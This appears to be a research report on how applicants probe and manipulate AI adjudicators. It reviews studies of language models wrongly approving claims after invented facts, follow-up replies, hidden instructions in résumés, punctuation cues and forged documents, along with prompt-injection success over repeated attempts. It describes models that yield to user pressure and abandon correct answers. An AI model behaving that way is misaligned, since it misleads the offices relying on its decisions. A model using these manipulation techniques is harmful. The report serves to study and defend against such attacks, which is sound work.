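But honest bookkeeping is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Of the notified companies, 28% had first reported no revenue, and more than half of the notices concerned gaps above $50,000. If companies had forgotten part of their business, the forgotten part should have been about as profitable as the rest, but the two profit rates were almost uncorrelated. Companies also favoured costs that are hard to check, adding to "Other Administrative Costs" more often than to any other line.

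The study has no randomised control group. The authority sent notices to companies with large gaps, and those companies chose whether to amend their returns. However, fewer than 1% of the companies that received no notice amended their returns in the same period, so the notices almost certainly caused the changes. The comparison between vague and specific notices is weaker, because the two kinds went out at different times and the authority selected the companies for each somewhat differently.

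The study follows a single revision rather than a search, so we can't call this probing, but it shows what applicants may do with feedback. When they learned the exact number the authority had, many reported that number and no more. When the authority checked one line of the return, they made up the difference on a line it couldn't check. Applicants are likely to respond the same way to an AI adjudicator that names the item it objects to, so it needs to check what else changed in the next version.

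### Bunching

The cluster of companies at the authority's figure is an example of bunching, in which unusually many returns fall at a point that benefits the filers. Economists measure bunching by estimating how many returns would fall near that point if it offered no benefit, and subtracting that estimate from the actual number. If a typical $100 band contains 400 returns and the band just below a tax threshold contains 900, about 500 filers have probably moved there.

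Bunching alone doesn't show whether taxpayers stayed below a threshold by doing less business or by reporting falsely. A café owner can close early in the last month of the year, or stay open and leave cash sales off the return.

Evidence from Ecuador makes it possible to tell these apart. The notices arrived long after the tax years had ended, so companies could no longer change what they had sold, only what they reported. The tax authority wrote only to companies that had reported less than its own figure, so none of them matched it beforehand. Of those that amended their returns after learning the figure, more than a third matched it to the dollar.

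The figure was probably too low in most cases, because the authority's records left out most cash sales to ordinary shoppers. So although a company might match the figure because it is correct, an honest company would usually have reported more. Another clue is that companies that weren't told the figure admitted, on average, to barely a third of the gap the authority had found, even though they could have worked out their true revenue from their own books.

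Applicants can bunch at a published threshold without searching for it, so bunching at a hidden one would be much stronger evidence of probing. On myTax, the limit presumably varies with each person's income, occupation and history, so a chart of raw claims could look smooth even if people were bunching. The tax office would have to measure how far each claim falls below that person's own limit. If thousands of claims finish within a few dollars of these unpublished limits, people are finding them somehow.

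### Goods that change category at the border

The best-known evidence from customs is a 2004 study by the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei, which compared Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Each extra percentage point of Chinese import tax was associated with about 3% more evasion, measured by the gap between the two sets of records.

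The gap also tended to be larger when similar products carried lower taxes. Suppose Hong Kong records 1,000 units of a product taxed at 40% and 1,000 units of a similar one taxed at 20%. If Chinese customs records 800 of the first and 1,200 of the second, importers probably declared about 200 units of the first product as the second. This is the tool-case trick from the start of the report, repeated across a country's trade. Fisman and Wei also found signs that importers understated the value of their goods.

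Importers didn't need to probe to find the category with the lower tariff, because tariff schedules are public. Trade totals also don't show how many descriptions an importer tried. Still, the study is strong evidence that importers consider the tariff when they choose a category.

Importers also seem to adapt to enforcement. Carrillo and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Dean Yang found that when the Philippines cracked down on one way of avoiding customs duty, importers shifted to another. We can't tell from the rules against repeat ruling requests and port shopping how often importers retry the same goods.

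### Patents, where refusal is never final

After an examiner at the US patent office issues a "final rejection", the applicant can still pay a fee to continue the examination or file a follow-up application, and can do so repeatedly.

The law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman argue that repeat applications give an overloaded patent office a reason to grant patents. If each review takes 20 hours and 70% of applicants come back after each refusal, an application that the office always refuses will need 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, reviews on average. Refusing it therefore takes about 67 hours of staff time, while granting it at the first review takes 20. In a 2015 study, they found evidence that the office leans towards granting patents, which is consistent with this incentive.

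If they are right, persistence can succeed even when the applicant learns nothing from each refusal, because it wears down the office. An AI adjudicator would probably resist this pressure better than the staff who hear appeals against its refusals.

Patent applicants openly search for what will pass. They often start by claiming a broad invention and narrow the claim after the examiner objects. Most of this isn't gaming, because a narrower claim covers less and may well deserve a patent when the broad one didn't. An applicant who files nearly the same claim again and hopes for a more generous examiner is closer to gaming. A count of repeat applications includes both, so we can't infer from a high count how much gaming goes on.

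### How often refused borrowers return

Loan applications give a rough idea of how often people try again. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, studied an Asian company that makes loans of about $450. Between January 2015 and September 2017, it received 311,200 applications from 139,454 people. About 38% of them applied more than once, and these repeat applicants averaged 4.2 applications each.

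Many of the repeat applicants were taking out a new loan after repaying the last one. The repeat applicants made about 171,700 applications after their first, and the company approved about 106,400 of all their applications, including the first ones. At most one application can directly follow each approval. So even if every approved borrower returned, at least 65,300 applications must have come straight after a refusal.

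The company refused about 175,300 applications, so people reapplied after at least 37% of its refusals, and possibly as many as 68%. So reapplying for small online loans was common even before chatbots.

The data don't show what these people changed. Some may have found a better job, and others may have altered the income on the form. A person could also get a better result without changing anything, because the company assigned applications to staff at random and a second application could reach a more lenient reviewer. A tax or permit office shouldn't use the 37% as an estimate of its own retry rate, since people short of cash have an unusually strong reason to reapply.

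### Does AI make people search more?

There is no good causal evidence yet that AI leads taxpayers to search for claims that will pass. Information Age's *Don't trust AI or finfluencers this tax time, ATO says* reports that the Australian tax office urged people during the 2026 tax season to get their information from its own website or app, or from a registered professional. The Australian Taxation Office's *From hacks to half truths* says taxpayers remain accountable for their returns even if AI tools helped prepare them. These warnings suggest that officials are worried, but bad advice from a chatbot is a different problem from a deliberate search. The forged documents in Norway and the surges in government requests show that people use AI in their dealings with the state, but not that anyone is testing one version of a claim after another.

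An experiment could test directly whether applicants search for what will pass. Researchers could give volunteers a set of receipts and a practice tax form with hidden limits, and let a random half use an AI agent. They would pay everyone according to the refund they get, with a penalty if a random audit catches a false claim. Because the researchers would know the true expenses and record every entry, they could count both the attempts and the false claims.

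AI might also make probing harder to detect. Someone who asks a chatbot what electricians usually claim could enter a believable false figure on the first try. The figure would trigger no warning, and the log would show only one entry.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the evidence by how directly it shows probing.

| Evidence | Did anyone measure repeated attempts? | Did people respond to feedback? | Can we tell false claims from true ones? |
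|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador's revenue notices | One revision | Yes | Partly |
| Australian trial of tax warnings | No published count | Yes, in a randomised trial | No |
| US patent applications | Yes | Yes, often by narrowing the claim | No |
| Small online loans | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Chinese import records | No | No | Partly |
| Australian accountants' testimony | No | Described but not measured | No |
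| Warnings about AI tax advice | No | No | No |

The top two studies could reasonably swap places. The Australian trial has the stronger design and a setting much closer to an AI adjudicator, but only the Ecuadorian study provides much evidence on whether people's new answers were true. The accountants describe probing more exactly than anyone else, and they rank low only because nobody has checked whether they are right. The Australian tax office is best placed to check, since it runs the form, sets the limits and can ask for receipts.

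## Can language-model adjudicators be talked round?

Probing helps an unqualified applicant only if some version of the application passes. A language-model adjudicator reads whatever the applicant writes, so a better story might be enough to get an application approved. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, the source of the earlier claim about the broken mixer and plates, Yao and colleagues tested this with customers who argued, pleaded, threatened and lied.

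Claude Haiku 5.5 approved that claim after the customer replied about an attached receipt. But when the researchers copied the reply word for word into the note on a fresh copy of the claim, Haiku refused it because an unverified mention of a receipt didn't satisfy the rule.

### 130 requests that should fail

The researchers needed requests with an undisputed right answer. They had a language model draft requests under 12 written policies, covering shopping and insurance claims, university administration and banking. Two models then judged each request without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only those where both agreed with it. That left 130 requests that clearly fail the rules and 15 that clearly meet them. Two people checked 53 of these and agreed with the intended decision every time.

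Each of the 130 fails only because the fact sheet lists as absent one item the rules require, such as a receipt or an exam invigilator's report. The adjudicator sees the numbered rules, a fact sheet labelled as verified, and a note labelled as the customer's own words. It is told to apply the rules to the verified facts, so an approval that relies on the note is wrongful.

Lying is unusually easy here because each application has only one gap, which a single false sentence can fill. Real applications often fail in several places. The adjudicator also has to approve or refuse at once, whereas a real office could ask to see the receipt.

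Besides Haiku, Yao and colleagues tested three other small current models: Seed-2.0-Mini, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They ran each of the four with and without a reasoning step before the answer, calling each combination a setting. They also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model that always reasons.

### Arguments, insults and invented facts

The first round compared five kinds of customer note with a neutral one about filling in the form:

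- An argument for approval that uses only the verified facts.
- An emotional appeal.
- Insults, with a threat to have the adjudicator replaced.
- A false claim that a supervisor has already approved the request.
- An invented fact that would supply the missing item.

Arguments, appeals and insults raised the rate of wrongful approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points in any setting, and sometimes lowered it. Without the reasoning step, an invented fact raised the rate by 5.7 to 22.1 points, depending on the model. Reasoning reduced that effect for DeepSeek, Luna and Haiku, but not for Seed, whose rate rose by 28.2 points with reasoning. Seed also approved 42.1% of the requests that claimed a supervisor's approval when it used reasoning, compared with 3.6% when it didn't. An office therefore can't assume that reasoning makes a model harder to fool.

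Some errors needed no manipulation at all. DeepSeek without reasoning approved 14.4% of these requests when the customer wrote only the neutral note.

The design partly explains why argument failed, since the rules in these cases left nothing to argue about. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests customer-service models on simulated customers, reports a similar result. In a pilot with one model, customers' behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy offered some way to get what they wanted.

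### The same claim, sent later

In the second round, every request began with the neutral note, and when the model refused, the customer sent a follow-up. Follow-ups that invented facts often worked, but polite requests to reconsider and emotional appeals won at most 1.9% of cases.

To test whether timing mattered, the researchers sent each invented fact in several positions. The two most similar positions were a second note inside the original request and a separate message after the one-word scripted reply "Noted." The table gives the percentage of cases that should clearly have been refused but were wrongly approved in each setting.

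| Setting | Only note on a fresh request | Second note inside the request | Separate message after "Noted." | Reply to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 39.2 | 52.4 | 74.5 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| Luna, no reasoning | 19.6 | 46.4 | 62.1 | 36.6 |
| Haiku, no reasoning | 8.6 | 18.5 | 28.4 | 44.0 |
| Haiku, reasoning | 3.0 | 7.8 | 13.8 | 22.4 |
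| Seed, no reasoning | 36.2 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 80.3 |
| Seed, reasoning | 46.7 | 51.4 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Excluding Sol, the separate message did 5 to 43 points better than the same words inside the request in six of the seven settings. When the researchers repeated the comparison, they reproduced the gap in four settings. For Haiku, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

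The two versions also had slightly different labels, "Reply" and "Additional note". When the labels were identical, a clear gap of 21 to 41 points remained in three settings: DeepSeek and Luna without reasoning, and Seed with reasoning. The evidence that timing alone matters is strong for those three and weaker for the rest.

In all seven settings, the same claim was approved 14 to 49 points more often in a reply to a refusal than in a fresh request. The refusal itself wasn't the cause, because follow-ups did at least as well after a scripted reply that made no decision. Except with Seed, fresh requests explaining that the customer was appealing a refusal were approved at most 3 points more often than ordinary ones. Haiku with reasoning approved 22.4% of replies but only 1.7% of these written appeals. An office that uses such a model could therefore avoid many wrongful approvals by reviewing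 each new claim from scratch instead of continuing the conversation.

GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the 130 requests in any condition. For replies to a refusal, the result rests on 108 cases with one try each, which puts the true approval rate below 2.7% with 95% confidence. This is encouraging, but at 2.7% an unqualified applicant would still have a 24% chance of approval over ten independent attempts. Sol was also one of the two models that helped choose the cases, so the set contains none that it judged doubtful from the start.

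### What further attempts added

The arithmetic for repeated attempts assumes that every try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier tries. The researchers could check this in three settings: DeepSeek with reasoning, and Haiku with and without it. They sent third and fourth customer messages for the 471 requests still refused in these settings, and got one approval in 782 calls.

Later messages won far fewer approvals than they would have if each try had been independent. In the most resistant of the three settings, the first invented fact sent in reply to a refusal worked 14% of the time. At that rate, 782 later messages would have won about 112 approvals. For Haiku with reasoning, three independent tries at 22.4% each would give a customer a 53% chance of success. If the second and third tries instead succeed about once in 782 calls, the customer's total chance stays below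 23%.

The pattern resembles the earlier example in which a few applications hit a weak spot and the rest never pass. The model may have granted the vulnerable requests after the first follow-up, or it may tend to keep refusing once it has refused twice in a conversation. The difference matters for a rate limit, because starting a new application would gain the applicant little in the first case but restore the chance of success in the second.

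The result also excludes the settings in which persuasion worked most easily. The language model that wrote the customers' follow-ups was told only that the request had been refused. A real applicant usually gets a reason, which makes it easier to invent a fact that would change the decision.

### Three defences and what they cost

The researchers tried adding a broad rule to the adjudicator's standing instructions that everything the customer writes is an unverified claim, never a fact. Separately, they tried ending the conversation with a line saying that the office had rechecked the records and found them unchanged. They meant this line to prevent a later message from making "none on file" look out of date.

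The table shows the percentage of clear refusals that each setting approved when the customer sent the invented fact. In the last column, the message followed a scripted promise to consider any additional information before deciding.

| Setting | Reply to a refusal, no defence | With the "records unchanged" line | With the "unverified" instruction | With the instruction, after a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
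| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 85.4 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Luna, no reasoning | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Haiku, no reasoning | 44.0 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 15.9 |
| Haiku, reasoning | 22.4 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Seed, no reasoning | 80.3 | 61.0 | 58.7 | 66.5 |
| Seed, reasoning | 95.3 | 74.8 | 40.7 | 61.2 |

The instruction brought approvals down to 5.2% or less for three of the four model families, but only partly corrected Seed. It was also much less effective for DeepSeek and Haiku without reasoning once the adjudicator had promised to consider more information. A narrower instruction, covering only what customers add after a decision, failed in the same way.

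Yao and colleagues therefore advise offices to avoid such promises, although an honest applicant with a late receipt needs to know that the office will look at it. An office could instead promise to check new documents and add them to the record before deciding, but nobody has tested whether that wording is safer.

With the "records unchanged" line, only Seed with reasoning still had a clear gap between a separate message and the same words inside the request, at 35.5 points. But a model without a clear gap can still be unsafe. DeepSeek without reasoning still approved 42% of the invented facts that arrived after "Noted." The line also has to be true, so someone or something must recheck the records after each message.

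Neither defence did much harm to the 15 requests that clearly qualified. The models approved them in 207 of 210 decisions with the instruction, 208 with the line, and 205 with neither. But these customers added nothing of substance in their follow-ups, so the results may not hold for people who return with new evidence.

Haiku did worse on that harder test. The researchers took the refused requests and added confirmation of the missing item to the fact sheet, so that the customers now qualified. Without reasoning, Haiku approved 86.2% of these requests normally and 76.7% under the instruction. With reasoning, approvals fell from 93.1% to 86.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the confirmation came instead in a message headed as an update to the fact sheet, Haiku's approvals with reasoning fell from 97.0% to 75.0%.

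Whether the instruction does more good than harm depends on how many of the people who reply to a refusal are lying. Suppose 1,000 people reply, 900 with evidence that the office has confirmed and 100 with an invented fact. At the rates for Haiku without reasoning, the instruction would prevent about 43 wrongful approvals and cause about 86 wrongful denials. If the two errors are equally bad, the instruction is worthwhile only when at least 18% of those who reply are lying.

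All these defences faced fixed messages. Nobody rewrote the claims to get round the instruction, as a determined applicant would.

### Instructions hidden in an application

An applicant can also ignore the rules and write instructions to the software. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four openly available models as screeners of job applications, using invented résumés. Some résumés contained text telling the screener what to decide. A permit applicant could put similar text in the drawings or an attachment, perhaps too faint for a person to notice.

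With no protection, three of the four models often obeyed instructions in the résumé. Roy and colleagues tried to separate the résumé from the screener's real instructions by warning the model that the résumé was material to assess, putting markers around it, or replacing every space in it with a special character to mark it as outside text. In the best results, obedience fell from about 96% to below 6%. The warning was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying even with the special characters.

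The researchers also tested requests from people inside the organisation. When an ordinary user asked the models to drop a required qualification and shortlist the candidate, they complied 65% of the time if their instructions contained only the hiring rule. Telling them who was allowed to change the rule cut this to 6%, and also marking the user's words cut it to about 1%. Three of the four models still carried out every request from a properly authorised user, so the defence didn't work by making them refuse everything. An adjudicator that receives an approval supposedly from a supervisor should likewise get the sender's identity from the login system and ignore any identity claimed in the message.

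In all 93 cases where an attack reversed the decision, the new justification had a fault, such as marking a missing qualification as met. Only eight of the 2,098 cases where the decision held had such a fault. An office could compare the model's stated findings with the source documents and send any mismatch to a person, but it would need a reliable way to make that comparison. The attacks here were also, again, fixed.

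### Order, format and punctuation

Models can also respond to things nobody intended as persuasion, such as the order of applications. When Roy and colleagues showed the screeners two résumés side by side, all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. This matters for grants and other competitive awards, but a permit office can avoid the problem by judging each application alone.

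Judging applicants one at a time can also hide differences in their qualifications if the office asks only for a yes or no. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a candidate in every run, even after the researchers had removed three required qualifications. The removals lowered its average score out of 100 from 72 to 59.5 but didn't change the verdict. Asking for a finding on each requirement reveals more, but the models again varied widely, and detected between 26% and 87% of the removed qualifications.

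Liu (2026), in *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, found a stranger weakness. Liu asked models to mark answers only by their final value. Each answer gave the correct number first and a wrong one at the end, so the right verdict was always "incorrect". Liu then made a trivial change to the punctuation between the two numbers.

| How the software ordered the request's fields | Wrongly accepted before the edit | Wrongly accepted after it |
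|---|---|---|
| As originally written | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Alphabetically | 2 of 200 | 52 of 200 |

These figures are for Jev, a model built to choose among named options. It passed Liu's basic competence checks under both orderings, so an office that ran only those checks would have seen nothing wrong. GPT-6 Sol accepted no wrong answer in any version, though six of its responses were missing.

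The effect is narrow, appearing almost entirely when the final number was far too large. An earlier test on 200 other questions had found no effect under the original ordering. A few lines of ordinary code could have picked out the final number and avoided the problem. But applicants know what number a building rule requires and can easily mention it before the real one. A software update that reorders a form's fields could also change which applications pass, so the office should repeat its manipulation tests after each update.

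### Rewording the same facts

The importer in the tool-case story needed an adjudicator whose answer would change when the same goods were described differently. The closest evidence from tax law is fairly reassuring. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) paraphrased 172 short tax cases without changing any facts or numbers and asked 12 models whether a stated conclusion followed from the law. Average accuracy was 88.8% on the original wording and 88.2% on the paraphrases.

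Changing the facts caused more errors. On a separate set of cases that required calculation, altering the numbers cut average accuracy from about 93% to 83%. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 95% when the models only translated the facts into code and a program applied the law. Kordjamshidi and colleagues suspect that the models had partly memorised the original cases, which are public. That is another argument for letting ordinary code apply the rules, and a reason to distrust high scores on published tests.

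However, a model's accuracy can stay the same while its decisions change. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right under each of two wordings. It may make the same ten mistakes both times, or ten different ones. If they are different, 20 decisions change with the wording, and an applicant who can try both has twice as many chances of a favourable mistake. Kordjamshidi and colleagues report overall accuracy, which can't distinguish between the two. Their paraphrases were also neutral, whereas an applicant would search for the wording that helps.

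Studies that reword the question itself find more instability. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 models used as judges and found that, on all four tasks, the judges' answers were less consistent when a request was reworded than when it was repeated exactly. The drop was large enough to matter in practice on two of the tasks.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether insurance policies covered 138 losses, phrasing each question in nine ways. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and case produced the same answer to all nine phrasings. But most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and some phrasings contained double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine phrasings in about half of the cases.

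Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", which means varying a question until the model gives the desired answer. An applicant to a tax office can't do this, because the office writes the question. An official who wants a particular result could, so the office should settle on one wording and record every change to it.

Language models can give inconsistent answers in hard cases even when nobody rewords the question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave leading models of the time 500 difficult disputes drawn from real cases, and the models sometimes named different winners when asked the identical question again. Newer models may be more consistent, but an applicant facing an unstable adjudicator could overturn a rejection without any skill, by submitting the same application again.

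### Close calls, forged documents and agents with tools

The strongest adjudicator in the follow-up experiment kept refusing requests that the rules clearly don't allow. The experiment left out three situations, though, and how much the result should reassure an office depends on whether it also holds in those.

Close calls leave room for arguments to change the decision. In Yao and colleagues' past-cases experiment, even GPT-6.1 Sol's decisions on close calls shifted with the facts of the cases shown beside them. Applicants could also misstate the law they cite. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about EU law along with subtly altered legal texts, and found that the models tended to trust false material that seemed authoritative. Larger models were more prone to this, although the study didn't include the strongest current ones.

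To settle the matter, researchers could take requests that the strongest model sometimes approves and sometimes refuses. Keeping the facts the same, they would submit each request several times unchanged, several times reworded, and several times with an argument or a false citation. They need the unchanged copies because a model that approves a request 40% of the time will approve at least one of three identical copies 78% of the time, and without that comparison researchers could wrongly credit the wording. If rewording and argument don't make approval more likely than resubmitting the same text, the office should worry about the number of attempts rather than what applicants write.

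The customer in the follow-up experiment only claimed to have a receipt, so the experiment didn't test forged documents. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, showed medical scans to four small models that read images, then had a user dispute their correct answers, sometimes with a fake prescription and sometimes with words alone. The models abandoned 80.1% of those answers.

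The prescription had opposite effects on different models. Under one script it raised the share of abandoned answers from 45.9% to 89.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Under another it lowered the share from 77.7% to 50.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, apparently because the document led the model to re-examine the scan. In 915 conversations a model rejected the prescription and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of these it abandoned that answer later. An adjudicator can therefore reject a poor document and still reach the decision the applicant wanted.

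These models are far weaker than GPT-6.1-Sol, and the prescription was a crude template. A better experiment would give the strongest model the same clear refusals with either a genuine or a forged receipt attached as an image. In half the cases, the model could also ask the shop for its record of the sale. If it approves genuine and forged receipts equally often without the shop's record, it can't judge documents by their appearance. Human judgement shouldn't be treated as the right answer, because in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people wrongly called real receipts and lists synthetic in 51.3% of cases, often because of ordinary creases and blurring.

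Agents with tools can do more damage than a model that only returns a verdict, because they can change records. In *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), simulated fraudsters called four banking agents that could look up customers, reset PINs and move money. The agents handled between 49% and 65% of the 107 attacks safely. In 17 of the attacks, the caller first made a failed attempt or revealed something suspicious, then made a request that would otherwise have been acceptable. The two better agents withstood eight or nine of these attacks, and the two weaker ones withstood four each.

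These attacks are closer to real probing than anything in the follow-up experiment, but the results are preliminary. Each agent faced each attack once, and another model graded the transcripts. The test included no honest customers, so we can't tell whether the safer agents were just refusing more. The four agents were also given the relevant bank policies. When one had to find the policies itself, its success rate fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

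To settle this, researchers would give the 130 clear refusals to an agent built on the strongest model, with tools for searching records, updating the fact sheet and issuing approvals. Callers could change their approach after failing, and an equal number of honest callers would bring real evidence. The researchers would inspect the records as well as the decisions. In the follow-up experiment, no customer could change the fact sheet. If an agent writes "receipt supplied" on it because a caller said so, it records an unverified claim as verified. Every later check would then approve the request, which would be the correct decision if the record were true.

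## How to measure robustness to probing

To distinguish a robust adjudicator from one that refuses every application, a test has to include applicants who qualify, and it has to follow every applicant through several attempts. A program that refused everyone would match GPT-6.1-Sol's perfect record on the 130 clear denials, and no rewording, threat or invented receipt would change its decisions.

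### Five measures

Suppose a test contains n applications that don't qualify and m that do, and each applicant may make up to k attempts. Five numbers describe the result:

- Wrongful approvals within k attempts: W(k) = unqualified applications that pass at least once in k attempts ÷ n.
- Flip rate: S = pairs that get two different decisions ÷ all pairs, where both applications in a pair state the same facts in different words.
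- Cost of one wrongful approval: C(k) = everything applicants spend on unqualified applications ÷ the number of wrongful approvals they get.
- Wrongful denials: D = qualified applications that fail at the first attempt ÷ m.
- Recovery: R(k) = qualified applications that fail at first but pass by attempt k ÷ all qualified applications that fail at first.

Spending in C(k) includes effort and risk as well as money. If a rewrite costs five cents and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a wrongful approval costs an average of $2.50. If the office also checks one attempt in ten and fines false claims $1,000, each attempt costs about $100 on average and succeeds 1.8% of the time. A wrongful approval then costs about $5,600, more than the $5,000 it was worth in the earlier examples. The cost per approval falls if applicants can reuse what they learn. A broker who spends $10,000 finding a wording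 that works for a thousand clients pays $10 per approval, so a test should report the cost of the first success separately from the cost of later ones.

The first three measures improve when an adjudicator refuses more applicants. Refusing everyone gives W(k) = 0, S = 0 and an infinite price, but it also raises D to 100%. An adjudicator that never changes its first answer keeps W(k) as low as W(1), but its R(k) is zero. The share of qualified people who are still not approved at the end is D × (1 − R(k)). This share should be reported with the social burden defined earlier, which is what the other qualified people spent to get approved.

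The two adjudicators in this table are invented. A judges every attempt from scratch, while B nearly always repeats its first answer. Each receives 1,000 unqualified and 1,000 qualified applications, with up to ten attempts per application at $2 per attempt.

| Measure (invented figures) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals at the first attempt, W(1) | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Wrongful approvals within ten attempts, W(10) | 9.6% | 2.2% |
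| Flip rate on unqualified applications, S | 2.0% | 0% |
| Cost of one wrongful approval, C(10) | $200 | $890 |
| Wrongful denials at the first attempt, D | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Recovery within ten attempts, R(10) | 96% | 15% |
| Qualified applicants still refused after ten attempts | 0.2% | 6.8% |

A would do better on an ordinary accuracy test because it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds on first attempts, but B would do better on a test of resistance to probing because it lets through less than a quarter as many unqualified applicants over ten attempts. The best choice depends on what share of applicants qualify. Among 10,000 persistent applicants of whom 9,000 qualify, A makes about 114 lasting mistakes and B about 634. If only half qualify, A makes about 490 and B about 450. With approvals worth $5,000, probing is profitable against both, so the office would need checks and fines with either.

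### What an average error rate hides

Suppose two adjudicators each wrongly approve 2% of unqualified applications in a test that submits each application once. The first has a 2% chance of wrongly approving each one, while the second always approves the same 2% and always rejects the rest.

Submitting each application a second time separates them. These are the average results for 1,000 unqualified applications:

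| | 2% chance on every application | Certain approval of 2% of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the first try | 20 | 20 |
| Pass on both of the first two tries | 0.4 | 20 |
| Pass at least once in ten tries | 183 | 20 |

In general, let pᵢ be the chance that application i passes on one try. If tries are independent, then

share that pass twice in two tries = (average pᵢ)² + variance of pᵢ

The variance measures how much applications differ in vulnerability. It is zero for the first adjudicator and almost 2% for the second. For more attempts,

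W(k) = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k

An office can estimate this without knowing any pᵢ. If it runs an application r times and gets s approvals, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one approval is

1 − C(r − s, k)/C(r, k)

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from r. One approval in ten runs gives a 30% chance for three attempts. Averaging over all the unqualified applications gives W(3).

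A rate limit helps with the first adjudicator, whose errors build up with every try, but not with the second, where the vulnerable applications pass immediately. For the second, the office should look at the 20 applications that keep getting through and find out what they have in common.

### What security tests show about repeated attempts

Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, already take the number of attempts into account. An early government example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The institute tried to make an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five harmful tasks, such as sending a login code to a stranger. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25 attempts.

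Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports results for up to 200 attempts, including both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. The next table compares the observed results with what 1 − (1 − p)^k would predict if every scenario were equally vulnerable.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted success | Observed success |
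|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, benchmark of known attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5, writing code | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |

Every observed figure is below the prediction, as happens when some cases are much weaker than others. In the last test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Someone who knew only the average would wrongly expect persistence to work in almost any scenario. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

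These figures come from hijacked agents, so they don't predict how often a permit adjudicator would give in. But they show that cases can vary enough to make a formula based on the average badly wrong.

CAISI also recommends reporting each kind of harm separately, because the five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing someone's files and demanding a ransom. An office could likewise report its wrongful approvals separately by the value of what it approved, since wrongly approving 2% of apartment blocks is a bigger problem than wrongly approving 2% of garden sheds.

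### Clear cases and close calls

An office can build cases with known answers by deciding the facts first and writing the application afterwards. It might take a garden suite that complies with every rule, then move one wall so that it breaks a rule and change nothing else. The pair tests whether the adjudicator notices the fact that matters. People who haven't seen the intended answers should decide each case from the rules alone, and the office should drop the cases they disagree on.

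Graders who mark reasons as well as decisions need to be able to accept more than one reason for the same decision. Two people checked cases for Yao and colleagues' follow-up experiment. Both agreed with every intended decision, but on 39 clear denials, one named the intended unmet requirement in only 31 cases and the other in 34. In the rest, they cited a different rule that led to the same denial, such as a deadline that the missing evidence would have waived.

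One way to find close calls is to submit each request several times and keep those that get mixed decisions. Yao and colleagues picked the 65 requests for their past-cases experiment this way, with four tries each. Over 34 more tries, only 24 of the 65 had approval rates between 25% and 75%. Four tries are too few, because a request that the model approves only 5% of the time still has a 19% chance of getting mixed decisions. The office should use one batch of runs to choose close calls and a separate batch to measure what happens to them.

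### Checks that need no answer key

For a real close call there may be no agreed answer to mark against. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out a way to test models in that position. It adapts metamorphic testing, an older technique in which programmers check how a program's outputs relate to each other when they can't check any single output. The tester picks a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between the right answers, whatever those answers are. A model f is consistent if

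P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For a rewording, P is the condition that two applications state the same facts, and Q is the condition that they get the same decision. Other relations test more than wording. For example, if two plans are identical except that the second puts the wall further from the lot line, an adjudicator that approves the first plan's distance should approve the second's too.

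Fluri and colleagues ran this kind of check on bail decisions. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions edited to be plainly better or worse. In 78 cases the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The model is long out of date, but the example shows how a tester can prove an error without deciding who deserved bail.

When a case has a right answer and two wordings of it get different decisions, at least one of those decisions is wrong. If rewording changes the decision in 10% of pairs, at least 5% of all the decisions tested are wrong. Passing the test proves much less, because an adjudicator that makes the same mistake on both wordings also passes.

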